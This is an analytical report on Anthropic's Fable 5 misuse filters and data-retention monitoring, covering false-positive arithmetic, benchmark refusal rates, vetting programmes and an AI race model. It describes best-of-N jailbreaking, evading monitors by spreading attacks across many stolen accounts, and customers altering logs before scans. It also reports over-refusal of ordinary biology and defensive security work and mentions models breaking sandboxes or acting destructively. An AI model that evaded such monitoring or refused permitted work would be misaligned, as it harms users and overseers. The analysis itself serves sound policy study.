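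A visible filter may need to cover a wider range of requests than a hidden one, because people can probe it. When Anthropic apologized for its hidden limits on AI research, it said that "invisible safeguards can be targeted more narrowly" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Customers who want to be told whenever the filter intervenes may therefore face more interventions, at least at first.

### An illustration with a million sessions

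The following numbers are invented, but they show why even an accurate filter makes mostly mistakes. Suppose a vendor handles 1,000,000 sessions, 100 of them harmful. Its filter catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

Correct blocks: 100 × 0.99 = 99

False blocks: 999,900 × 0.05 = 49,995

The filter makes about 505 false blocks for every correct one because nearly all the customers are honest. If the vendor loosens the filter, false blocks fall by 60% and the share of harmful sessions it catches drops to 95%.

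| | Strict filter | Looser filter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False blocks | 49,995 | 19,998 | 29,997 fewer |
| Harmful sessions caught | 99 | 95 | 4 fewer |
| Harmful sessions missed | 1 | 5 | 4 more |

Customers see about 30,000 fewer blocks, but even the vendor may not notice that missed cases have risen from 1 to 5, because a session the filter missed looks like any other in the records.

The looser filter could still be the better one. It makes about 7,500 fewer false blocks for each extra harmful session it lets through. If each false block wastes $10 of a customer's time, the looser filter saves customers about $75,000 per missed session. A clumsy attempt to break into a small website may do less damage than that, while help with a dangerous virus could do far more. On this reasoning, a vendor should keep its biology filter much stricter than its cybersecurity filter, as Anthropic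 did at launch. But the damage may fall on someone other than the customer, so a vendor that listens only to its customers would loosen the filter too far.

### How often Fable 5's filters stepped in

At launch, Anthropic reported from early data that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026), a cybersecurity news site, pointed out that this figure counts every fallback, including correct ones. It is therefore an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false positive. If harmful sessions are as rare as in the illustration, though, the true share is nearly equal to that limit.

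The figure also depends on how long a session is. Suppose each request has a 0.25% chance of setting off the filter, independently of the others. A session of 20 requests then has about a 5% chance of at least one fallback:

1 − 0.9975^20 ≈ 0.05

In a session of 400 requests, which is plausible when a model works alone for hours, the chance of at least one block is about 63% if blocks fall at random. But blocks cluster by subject, so a long session on tax law might never trigger one. Still, most sessions are probably short, so an average over all of them could seriously understate how often the heaviest users are blocked, and those users provide most of the revenue.

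Outsiders got different results, mainly because they gave Fable 5 different work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested it before launch and recorded fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. Most of the tasks that triggered fallback were science questions. In a separate post, the company reported fallback on only 2% of the tasks in GDPval-AA, its test of real-world professional work.

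*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects results from other evaluators. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable outcomes. Some of the refused tasks were science questions that the filter labelled as cybersecurity or biology. Vals AI, a testing company, found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

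| Who measured | What they counted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions with any fallback | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in the Intelligence Index | About 8% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge | 9% |
| Artificial Analysis | Professional tasks in GDPval-AA | 2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks with checkable outcomes | About 35% |
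| *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* | Exam questions in eight subjects | 36% |

The 36% in the last row comes from a small independent test and needs careful interpretation. The testers used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects. They gave each question separately to Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and asked for only the letter of the answer. The filter blocked 43 questions. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 under the same conditions.

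All 43 blocked questions came from four subjects. The filter blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, along with 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. The overall block rate of 36% mostly reflects the testers' choice of subjects, since half the questions came from the four affected subjects, where the rate was 72%.

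The testers emphasised that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology. Each subject had only 15 questions, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 10% of the time, so the ranking is uncertain. The filter clearly blocked a lot of ordinary coursework, however, and Anthropic later confirmed that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The lack of blocks on computer security questions may mean that the cybersecurity filter reacts to practical tasks rather than textbook knowledge. If so, the questions on which Vals AI saw near-total refusal were probably closer to practical work.

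### What a block costs the customer

When a filter blocks a request, the harm to the customer depends heavily on whether a weaker model answers instead. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% with this fallback switched on. When it counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the model dropped from second place to 94th. On the overall Vals Index, the difference was only 0.22 percentage points. A software company might therefore hardly notice the filter, while a chemistry company without the fallback could find the product close to useless.

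The GPQA result supports Anthropic's argument for falling back to Opus 4.8 instead of refusing, because Opus evidently answered most of the blocked questions correctly. Falling back may hurt performance more on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 17.6% of those where the filter brought in Opus. The diverted tasks may also have been harder, so the filter may not explain the whole gap.

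In Anthropic's own tests, the cybersecurity filter interrupted work that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. The blogger paddo noticed this in the results for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation, engineering design and formal proofs (*The Cage Is in the Table Now*, 2026). Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although they are the same model with different safeguards. The difference is about three tasks.

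Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. But Anthropic could see which tasks the filter had interrupted, and it attributes the gap in a footnote to "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards". The word "earlier" suggests that Anthropic ran the test before finishing the filter it released, in which case customers of Fable 5.1 may have lost less than five points.

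Security professionals had more reason to complain than most. Rob T. Lee, the chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told the magazine CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine work to Opus 4.8 during initial testing. He had been using it for incident response, intrusion detection and basic forensics (examining a system after a break-in). All of this was defensive work, though it was only one expert's experience.

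Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Perla has a commercial interest in saying so, because his business benefits when customers use several vendors. But his account fits Ramp's payment records, which show that many businesses already pay both Anthropic and OpenAI.

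### Biology in August

Anthropic had promised from the start to narrow its filters, but its first change broadened them. When Fable 5 returned in July after the government's order, it had a new cybersecurity classifier that interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic began loosening the filters on 7 August, starting with biology.

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the rules behind the classifier to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. People asking about symptoms, laboratory results or coursework would now usually get an answer from Fable, and doctors would get more help with clinical tasks.

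Most of this probably comes from better precision. A rule that distinguishes a blood test from virus research lets the filter allow the first and still block the second. But Anthropic also narrowed the safety margin, which in June had covered requests that were almost certainly harmless. It said it had checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and on research that could be used for harm. That wording doesn't specify how often the classifier would miss such material, or whether it would miss more than the old one did.

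An average reduction of 85% also doesn't show which users benefited. Fable still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. If most biology questions come from patients and students, the filter could stop affecting nearly all of them while a drug company saw no improvement.

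### Cybersecurity in September

Fable 5.1 went on sale on 1 September with a reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* quotes Anthropic as saying this was "in part" because customers could now use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though still not to exploit them.

Anthropic counts a blocked request as a false positive if the classifier wasn't intended to block it. In June, the company intended to block searches for vulnerabilities because they could serve attack or defence. Once it decided to permit them, any search that a filter still blocked would be a false positive. A company can therefore reduce its false positives by changing what it intends to block, without improving the classifier.

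The new permission lets Fable 5.1 search for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but not in compiled binaries, the form in which computers run it. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of their own programs, while attackers often have only the binary. This distinction works poorly for open-source software, such as OpenBSD and FFmpeg, where Mythos Preview found old flaws, because attackers can get the source code too.

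Still, the permission probably added little danger. Opus 5 was already on sale, and Anthropic's tests suggest it was about as good at finding flaws in source code. In a test on open-source programs, Mythos 5.1 found at least a crash-causing flaw in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%. Mythos 5.1 was much better at developing exploits. In Anthropic's test, it turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 98.0% of trials, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5. Fable 5.1's filters still covered exploit development, where the model would have given an attacker the most extra help.

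The filter also became more precise, separately from the change in permission. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older Opus models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, such as repairing known flaws or responding to an incident, which Anthropic never meant to forbid. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 did, because Anthropic had kept a wider safety margin for the stronger model. The sample may not represent Fable's traffic, since engineers who bring their hardest problems to Fable may send different requests from those who use Opus.

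Fable 5.1's filter scored close to perfect on a set of clearly harmful requests. That is reassuring about obvious misuse, but a test this easy can't detect a small decline. In the illustration, the looser filter missed only four more harmful sessions in a million, all presumably among the hardest to recognise.

It is unclear how much the new permission, a better classifier and the undoing of July's tightening each contributed to the 60% reduction. The system card's general comparison is with Fable 5 at launch, but ITPro does not specify the baseline for the 60%. If the baseline was the filter used in July and August, part of the improvement only returned customers to where they had been in June.

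Anthropic also advertised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. This is probably the August improvement announced a second time, because the system card describes Fable 5.1's biological safeguards as the same as Fable 5's. Anyone who counted both announcements would conclude that biology blocks had fallen by almost 98%.

Artificial Analysis also tested the new version and reported that fallback models produced about 4% of the output in its Intelligence Index. This September figure is a share of tokens, while the 8% reported in June was a share of tasks, so the two can't be compared directly. For example, a blocked task with a one-word answer counts as a full task in the June figure but barely affects the September one.

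### Fable 5.2 in November

The next version, released on 9 November, produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing across Anthropic's own products. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, gives the breakdown as about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If those two subjects accounted for nearly all the blocks, about three-quarters of them must have been in cybersecurity:

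0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%

These reductions compound with the earlier ones. In cybersecurity, two successive cuts of 60% leave 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the original blocks. In biology, cuts of 85% and then 40% leave 0.15 × 0.6 = 9%. If 5% of sessions had set off the filters in June, fewer than 1% would do so in November. These figures are rough because Anthropic counted false positives or interventions in some announcements and all blocks in others.

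The November figure is also harder to interpret than September's, because a fall in blocks overall could mean that the filter makes fewer mistakes, stops fewer dangerous requests, or both. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's system), exploit development and most biology research, so the main prohibitions had not obviously changed.

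### Vetting as a way around the filter

Suppose that, in the illustration, 30,000 of the 49,995 false blocks affected professionals who could prove who they were. Giving them trusted access, a version with fewer filters, would remove as many false blocks as the looser filter did, and the vendor could still catch 99% of harmful sessions among everyone else. A vetting team can check whether a customer is a hospital or a security firm, whereas the filter's only evidence of a stranger's purpose is the wording of a request.

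This remedy took months to reach many of the people who needed it. At the June launch, Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to its existing partners and planned to let other cybersecurity organisations apply, but one of its executives told Axios there was no clear timeline. Anthropic also promised a small number of biology researchers access in the following weeks. By September the programme for life scientists, run in partnership with the US government, had enrolled its first participants, but according to paddo only American organisations could join. The cybersecurity programme did not yet include Mythos 5.1. One commenter who claimed to be a member complained that Fable was still unusable for building intrusion-detection systems.

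Access was much wider by the time Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which invited organisations in both fields to apply for Mythos through recently expanded programmes. Vetting still suits an established company better than a student or a freelance security tester, who may do equally harmless work but have fewer documents to prove it. Vetting also creates a risk that the filter doesn't, because a thief who takes over a vetted customer's account gets the model with fewer safeguards.

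Anthropic found a partial solution for customers who don't go through vetting. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, it argues that the risk is greatest when users can talk to the model directly and steer it. A user who receives only a finished product, such as a repair for a flaw, has much less opportunity to misuse the model. Claude Security, a service that scans a company's code and suggests repairs, works this way. Any company on Claude's Enterprise plan can use the service with Mythos 5.2, even without joining the cybersecurity programme. This helps a bank that wants to check its own software, but not a consultant who has to show a client that an attack would succeed.

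The service also fits Thompson's prediction that Anthropic would move its models' abilities from the API into its own products. A security firm that had hoped to build a similar scanner on Fable must either pass the vetting or compete with Anthropic using a weaker model. Selling only finished repairs has a good safety rationale, but it also gives the vendor a new line of business.

OpenAI also reserves its more advanced offensive help for vetted customers, so an unvetted engineer who needs a working exploit gains little by switching from Anthropic. An engineer whose defensive work only looks like an attack might gain more, because models differ widely in how much legitimate security work they refuse, as the study of the cyber-defence competition found.

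Anthropic's filters are the best documented, but not necessarily the strictest. Comparing them with OpenAI's or Google Gemini's would require sending the same harmless requests to all three and counting both open refusals and quiet transfers to a weaker model. Anthropic's figure of 5% of sessions isn't comparable to another company's refusal rate for single questions.

### Refinement or retreat?

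Anthropic has a good case that it was carrying out a plan when it revised the filters in August. On launch day, before most customers had encountered the filters, it said they were too broad and that it would narrow them. In the month before the launch, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. The August revision involved new rules, outside experts and retraining. If Anthropic had only wanted to silence complaints, it could have raised the threshold with much less work.

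Announcing a plan in advance doesn't prove much, however, because any vendor can foresee that customers will dislike a strict filter. The loosening also came at a convenient time for Anthropic, whose growth slowed sharply in the third quarter while it was preparing to sell shares. Axios described the September release as a set of measures to retain customers, including weaker filtering, lower costs and new privacy terms.

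A vendor learns about many of its false positives from users whose work was blocked. A company that responded to their complaints by improving its classifier would therefore loosen its filters at the same times as one that gave in to pressure.

The evidence suggests that the changes in August and September were refinements. The blocks on school biology and incident response protected almost nobody, and in September Anthropic kept the filter where Fable was most dangerous. The November reduction may or may not have been a refinement. Three weeks after releasing Fable 5.2, Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The pause suggests that the company saw limits to what its current filters could safely handle, but it doesn't show that the filters on Fable 5.2 were inadequate, since the next models would be more capable.

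People who think restrictions serve the vendor expected it to fix the blocks that lose it sales and keep the ones that hinder its rivals. Axios and Pogorelec describe reductions in blocking in cybersecurity and biology, where Anthropic had customers to lose, but not in distillation or AI development. That fits the prediction, but Anthropic estimated that its limit on AI development affected very little traffic, so there would have been few blocks there to remove.

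Vendors don't publish the figures needed to judge whether their safeguards withstand commercial pressure. Anthropic announces how much its blocks have fallen, but not how many there were, which industries they affected or how many customers left because of them. More important, it doesn't publish how many harmful sessions in real traffic its filters miss. It couldn't know the exact number, but it could estimate it by having experts review a random sample of the sessions its filters let through.

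There are good reasons to keep the details of successful attacks secret, but those reasons don't apply to an overall catch rate. An outside laboratory could keep a private set of difficult harmful requests, send them to each new version of a filter and publish only the share each version caught. About 300 requests would usually be enough to tell a filter that catches 99% from one that catches 95%.

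## What happens when safety monitoring conflicts with confidentiality?

Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule is the clearest case of customers changing a safeguard. The rule took effect with Fable 5 in June 2026 and was meant to catch misuse that shows up only across many requests. It applied even to customers whose contracts promised zero data retention. Banks and other large companies objected, and on 1 September Anthropic announced a replacement that it had worked out with more than 100 customers.

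### What a single request doesn't show

In *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt and hopes that one will work. Suppose a filter stops 99.5% of such attempts, each independently of the others. An attacker who sends 300 variations will probably get an answer anyway:

1 − 0.995^300 ≈ 0.78

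If the vendor spots the repetition after 20 attempts and closes the account, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 10%. The vendor could spot repetition on a single account by counting blocked requests, without storing anyone's text. But if the attacker sends 15 variations from each of 20 accounts, no account stands out, and the vendor has to compare the texts to link them.

Other attacks may never set off a filter. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes OpenAI's example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in a later conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect. A network administrator might ask either question during routine work. A thief using a bank's stolen password or API key is also hard to spot, because each request appears to come from the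 bank. Anthropic reported in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it had seen such thefts.

These examples show that a vendor needs to review past traffic, but not why the period should be 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic called only for "a meaningful period of time" and never argued for 30 days. A patient attacker could wait five weeks between steps, which is longer than a 30-day window would cover.

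By default, nobody at Anthropic could read the data. If an automated system flagged a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data and to delete nearly all of it after 30 days. But it could keep flagged conversations for up to two years, according to *Fable 5's Double Exposure* (Willing, 2026).

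### Why a bank couldn't simply agree

Forrester warned its clients that the rule overrode any zero-retention agreement they had negotiated and that they could not opt out. They could keep using older Claude models on the old terms, so they had to choose between confidentiality and Anthropic's best model.

A company that lets a new supplier hold sensitive data may have to notify all its customers, rewrite contracts and audit the supplier's storage. Rules also restrict who may see some of this data, such as privileged legal documents, non-public financial information and drug safety reports. A law firm can't easily let a reviewer at an AI company read a client's correspondence, even if the AI company carefully logs the access. Help Net Security concluded that customers objected more to who would do the review than to human review itself.

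Hospitals in the United States need a special agreement with suppliers that handle patient records, and Anthropic's agreement covers Fable only in certain configurations. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that storing the data would violate Europe's General Data Protection Regulation. That is probably too strong as a general claim, because the regulation lets companies hire others to hold personal data under certain conditions, but meeting them takes time and legal advice.

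Stored data can also reach people whom neither the vendor nor the customer intended. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article in The Batch, reports that in 2025 a court hearing The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs, including some that users had deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero retention, because it had never kept their data. A vendor's promise not to read the logs would not have given those customers the same protection.

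Customers who bought Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, also objected to sharing their data with Anthropic. Their data had stayed with AWS for every earlier model on Bedrock, but to use Fable 5 they had to choose a setting that sent prompts and answers to Anthropic, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS blocked requests from accounts set to zero retention instead of changing the setting without notice. By September, AWS kept the data and reviewed flagged conversations itself, so customers no longer had to send data to a second company, though a copy still remained outside their control.

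### Who held back, and what it cost Anthropic

Microsoft was the best-known company to hold back from using Fable 5 fully. According to TokenKarma, The Verge reported that Microsoft had limited its employees' use of the model because of the retention rule, and Reuters confirmed the report. The internal version of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, did not include Fable 5 but kept other Claude models because they ran under zero retention.

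Willing reported in June that Microsoft's lawyers were still reviewing the rule, although some accounts make the company's restriction on Fable 5 sound like a ban. The restriction had little time to matter at first, because the government's order took Fable 5 off the market three days after its launch. Microsoft's rivalry with Anthropic would not explain why it left the other Claude models in place. Microsoft also offered Fable 5 to its own cloud customers, so it evidently objected to the terms for its own data rather than to the model.

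The Batch reports, without giving a number, that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on reasoning puzzles, would not run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions to Anthropic.

Some companies publicly supported the rule. A copy of Anthropic's original help page, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, includes endorsements from the security chiefs of Stripe and the data company Databricks. In September Stripe also endorsed the replacement, saying it looked forward to keeping its logs in its own AWS account. Stripe may sincerely have preferred the second arrangement, but testimonials selected by a vendor are poor evidence of how many customers were content.

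According to The Batch, Anthropic acknowledged in an August risk report that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule, and that it could lose business unless its rivals did the same. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic also discussed Fable's data retention problems on page 49 of its share filing, and he lists them among the reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter.

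That explanation for the slowdown is Mowshowitz's own. Anthropic raised the problem with investors, which suggests it thought the effect on sales could matter but doesn't show how large the effect was. A bank that could not use Fable could keep buying Opus at about half the price per token, so Anthropic may have lost some of the bank's spending but kept it as a customer.

### OpenAI's competing offer

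OpenAI increased the commercial pressure on Anthropic to drop its data retention rule. On 19 August it promised that approved business customers could use its most capable models with zero data retention, and it previewed a monitoring system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions recent models that customers could use only if they let the provider keep sensitive content, a description that fits Fable 5.

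Under Private Safety Processing, the customer's prompts and answers stay on infrastructure the customer controls, and software looks for signs of misuse across related conversations. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. When the software flags suspected misuse, OpenAI learns its category and severity but does not see the text. OpenAI can then decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert, investigates it, and may send OpenAI the relevant text if it wants to appeal.

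OpenAI makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it keeps for human review even under zero retention.

OpenAI's offer of zero retention had limits. By default, OpenAI also keeps business customers' prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and customers need its approval to avoid this. It can withdraw zero retention from a customer, after written notice, if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe misuse. It may then keep conversations that its classifiers flag and have people read them. OpenAI's main advantage was therefore that it would keep approved customers' text only if it had a reason, whereas Anthropic's June rule applied to everyone.

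The written notice is fair to an honest customer, but it also warns a dishonest one that someone is about to look.

*Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) cites a Reuters report, published a day after OpenAI's announcement, that Anthropic planned to let companies keep the required data in their own cloud accounts. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, had already spent months working on the design with Anthropic. OpenAI's offer therefore probably did not start the redesign, but it gave Anthropic a strong reason to offer customers something immediately.

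### Logs in the customer's own cloud

Anthropic announced its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, together with Fable 5.1, narrower filters and cheaper rereading of stored text. Customers can store their logs in their own account with Amazon, Microsoft or Google, under their own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems scan a moving window of recent traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and signs of stolen passwords or keys.

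Flags go to the customer, whose staff decide what to do, and the customer can choose to have no human review by Anthropic. Anthropic still thinks human review is useful because a person can confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. Under the new system, a bank has to provide that person, and Help Net Security warned security teams that they now have to staff the alert queue. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the cloud company bills the customer for storage and transfers.

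The table compares what the vendor gets to see under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who holds the text | Who can read flagged text | What the vendor learns from a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June rule | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Approved reviewers at Anthropic, or later at AWS for Bedrock customers | The full text, if Anthropic reviews it |
| Anthropic's temporary zero retention | No supplier | No supplier | Only what the real-time filters detect |
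| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, if it chooses | The customer's staff | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing with zero retention | The customer | The customer's staff | Category and severity |

The customers got most of what they wanted. Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief of Wells Fargo, said the design was "exactly what we asked for". Anthropic kept its monitoring across many requests, which it had defended most strongly in June. It gave up possession of the text and, for customers who choose fully automated review, the right to read it.

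Popular AI correctly objected that moving a compulsory copy does not eliminate it. A court might still order the customer to hand it over. But a bank already stores its own records and has procedures for such orders, so a copy in its own account adds much less risk than one at a new supplier.

The Batch pointed out that software has to decrypt text to scan it, so the vendor's systems may still be able to read the data even if no employee can. When the article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design. Sholto Douglas, of Anthropic's technical staff, described the monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you", which suggests that the software may run on the customer's side. If so, the customer would have more control over where its text goes but would still depend on Anthropic's code.

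Anthropic may also be less able to improve its filters if it can't read the text. According to Forrester, Anthropic's stated purposes for the June rule included discovering new jailbreaks and reducing false positives. If a bank's staff resolve an alert without reporting it, Anthropic learns nothing from it. The customers with the strictest confidentiality rules are likely to share the least, even though their work may differ most from the traffic Anthropic can still read.

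### Zero retention before the replacement was ready

On 1 September Anthropic had a design for the new system but could not yet deliver it. In the meantime, it offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and later on Fable 5.2. This meant giving up the stored record of their traffic, which it had called necessary in June.

Anthropic limited the risk in several ways. The exemption covers a customer's own internal applications, and separate terms apply to certain products built on Claude. The real-time filters and usage policy still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse. Anthropic also chooses who is eligible, and a large bank is less likely to be planning an attack than an anonymous new customer.

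But Anthropic's own argument for monitoring weakens that last defence. Anthropic had emphasised the theft of passwords and keys from enterprise customers, and a thief who steals a bank's key also gets the bank's exemption. The bank's honesty doesn't stop the thief, which leaves the real-time filters that Anthropic had said were insufficient.

On Amazon Bedrock, the exemption runs until 31 December, 122 days from the announcement. The original rule had applied to every customer for only about 65 days on which Fable 5 was on sale, from 9 to 12 June and from 1 July to the end of August. A customer that got the exemption at once and kept it until it expired would therefore have used Fable 5 without retention for nearly twice that long.

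Large customers obtained exemptions, as people who expect commercial pressure to weaken safeguards had predicted. Anthropic also designed a system that keeps monitoring and adds privacy protections, as people who think safety and sales support each other had predicted. The order of events favours the first group. Anthropic could have kept the June rule for a few more months while it finished the replacement, but it chose to accept a gap in its monitoring rather than keep those customers waiting.

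By late November, some customers had the permanent system. On 23 November, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Anthropic was still admitting customers in phases, and applying did not guarantee access, according to its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* application form.

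Amazon was further behind. In November, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* still listed customer-held keys and storage as plans. When zero retention ends on Bedrock, AWS will keep all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days so that automated systems can check it. If AWS hasn't delivered customer-held storage by then, Bedrock customers will have to let AWS store a copy of their traffic, stop using the models or get another extension.

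For OpenAI's main models, by contrast, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, and eligible customers can ask it to keep none. This protects confidentiality better, but AWS might not store any part of an attack made up of requests that each look harmless.

In December Anthropic's default was still 30 days for every Mythos-class model, so the June rule continued to apply to businesses that had not qualified for an exemption or the new system. Anthropic bases eligibility on a customer's privacy and regulatory obligations, but a small clinic may have more trouble getting its attention than a bank that helped design the system.

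### If the misuser is the customer

Sending flags to the customer works well when an outsider has stolen the customer's key. The customer wants to stop the thief and can check things that Anthropic can't, such as whether the employee whose account sent the requests is on holiday. A dishonest employee is a harder case, but large companies already watch for misuse by insiders, and the customer's security team would normally handle the alert instead of the employee's manager. The arrangement fails if the dishonest employee is in charge of reviewing the alerts.

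It also fails if the company itself is the attacker. A firm that sells hacking services could read each flag as a warning to change its methods. It would also control the stored logs, so it might try to delete or alter them before the software scans them. Anthropic's announcement does not explain how the system would detect this.

Anthropic has other safeguards against dishonest customers besides flags. The filters still block individual requests, and Anthropic's enforcement systems still apply under the temporary exemption. Screening should also keep many dishonest firms out of the programme. But Anthropic has not disclosed whether it receives even a summary of a flag under the permanent system. If it doesn't, it might have no reason to investigate a customer that passes the screening and avoids the filters.

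OpenAI dealt with this more clearly. It receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to act, though it may have to decide without seeing what the customer wrote. A wrong decision could cut off an honest security firm, which would then have to reveal its text to clear itself. Anthropic could receive the same alert information without reading anyone's documents, and the banks would lose little of the privacy they asked for.

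A software company that builds products on Claude may have thousands of users, and it earns money from the same users it receives alerts about. It faces the same conflict between sales and safety as the vendor, often with fewer staff to investigate.

The monitoring is also meant to catch Claude acting destructively without being asked. Customers would probably complain about such behavior, since it might damage their own systems. Still, Anthropic has a stronger claim to see these alerts than alerts about human misuse, because it trained the model and is the only company that can correct it for everyone.

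### Attacks spread over several customers

Suppose the attacker with 300 variations has stolen keys from 20 different companies and sends 15 variations through each. If the monitoring software raises an alarm after 20 similar attempts at one company, no alarm goes off. A vendor holding all the traffic in one place could compare the requests and find the whole attack.

Anthropic may not have had a complete view even in June, because the cloud companies held some of the data. Its new system still looks for patterns across accounts, but it is unclear from the announcement whether those accounts can belong to different companies or only to the same one. Comparing logs across companies would at least take extra work, because each company's logs are in its own storage and under its own keys.

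A vendor could look for misuse spread across several customers without collecting everyone's text. Monitoring software could turn a suspicious request into a numerical fingerprint that is similar for similar requests, then send only the fingerprint to the vendor. Customers would need to know how much a fingerprint can reveal about the original text. OpenAI's category and severity labels reveal less, but they would show only that several customers had a similar kind of alert at about the same time. They would also miss any customer whose traffic wasn't suspicious enough to raise an alert.

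The banks could also pool their alerts through the group that helped design the system. An attacker who used one bank, one hospital and one retailer could still avoid notice, because no single industry would have enough of the evidence.

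## Do promises to hold models back survive competition?

A vendor that doubts its safeguards can withhold a finished model or postpone training the next one. This is riskier for the business than filtering and monitoring a model customers already use, because a rival may release an equally capable model in the meantime and take the customers. If the rival's safeguards are weaker, the public may be no safer.

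### A model of the race

Theorists studied this problem long before vendors had such products to delay. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

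In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if enmity is 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to firms, whose capability depends on their talent, money and other resources. Their enmity could come from lost sales or a belief that the rival would use the technology badly.

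Suppose two firms have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader sets its safety at 0.8, its score is 0, and the follower can win by setting its own safety just below 0.5. Winning that way is worth almost 0.5 to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the follower cuts its precautions and overtakes. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its own safety to 0.6, which gives it a score of 0.2:

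Follower overtakes, with safety just below 0.3: worth almost 0.3

Follower lets the leader win: 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3

The follower now gains nothing by overtaking, so the leader can stop cutting safety. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Here that is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. If the follower's capability rises to 0.7, the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster doubles to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.3 instead, the leader can maintain maximum safety.

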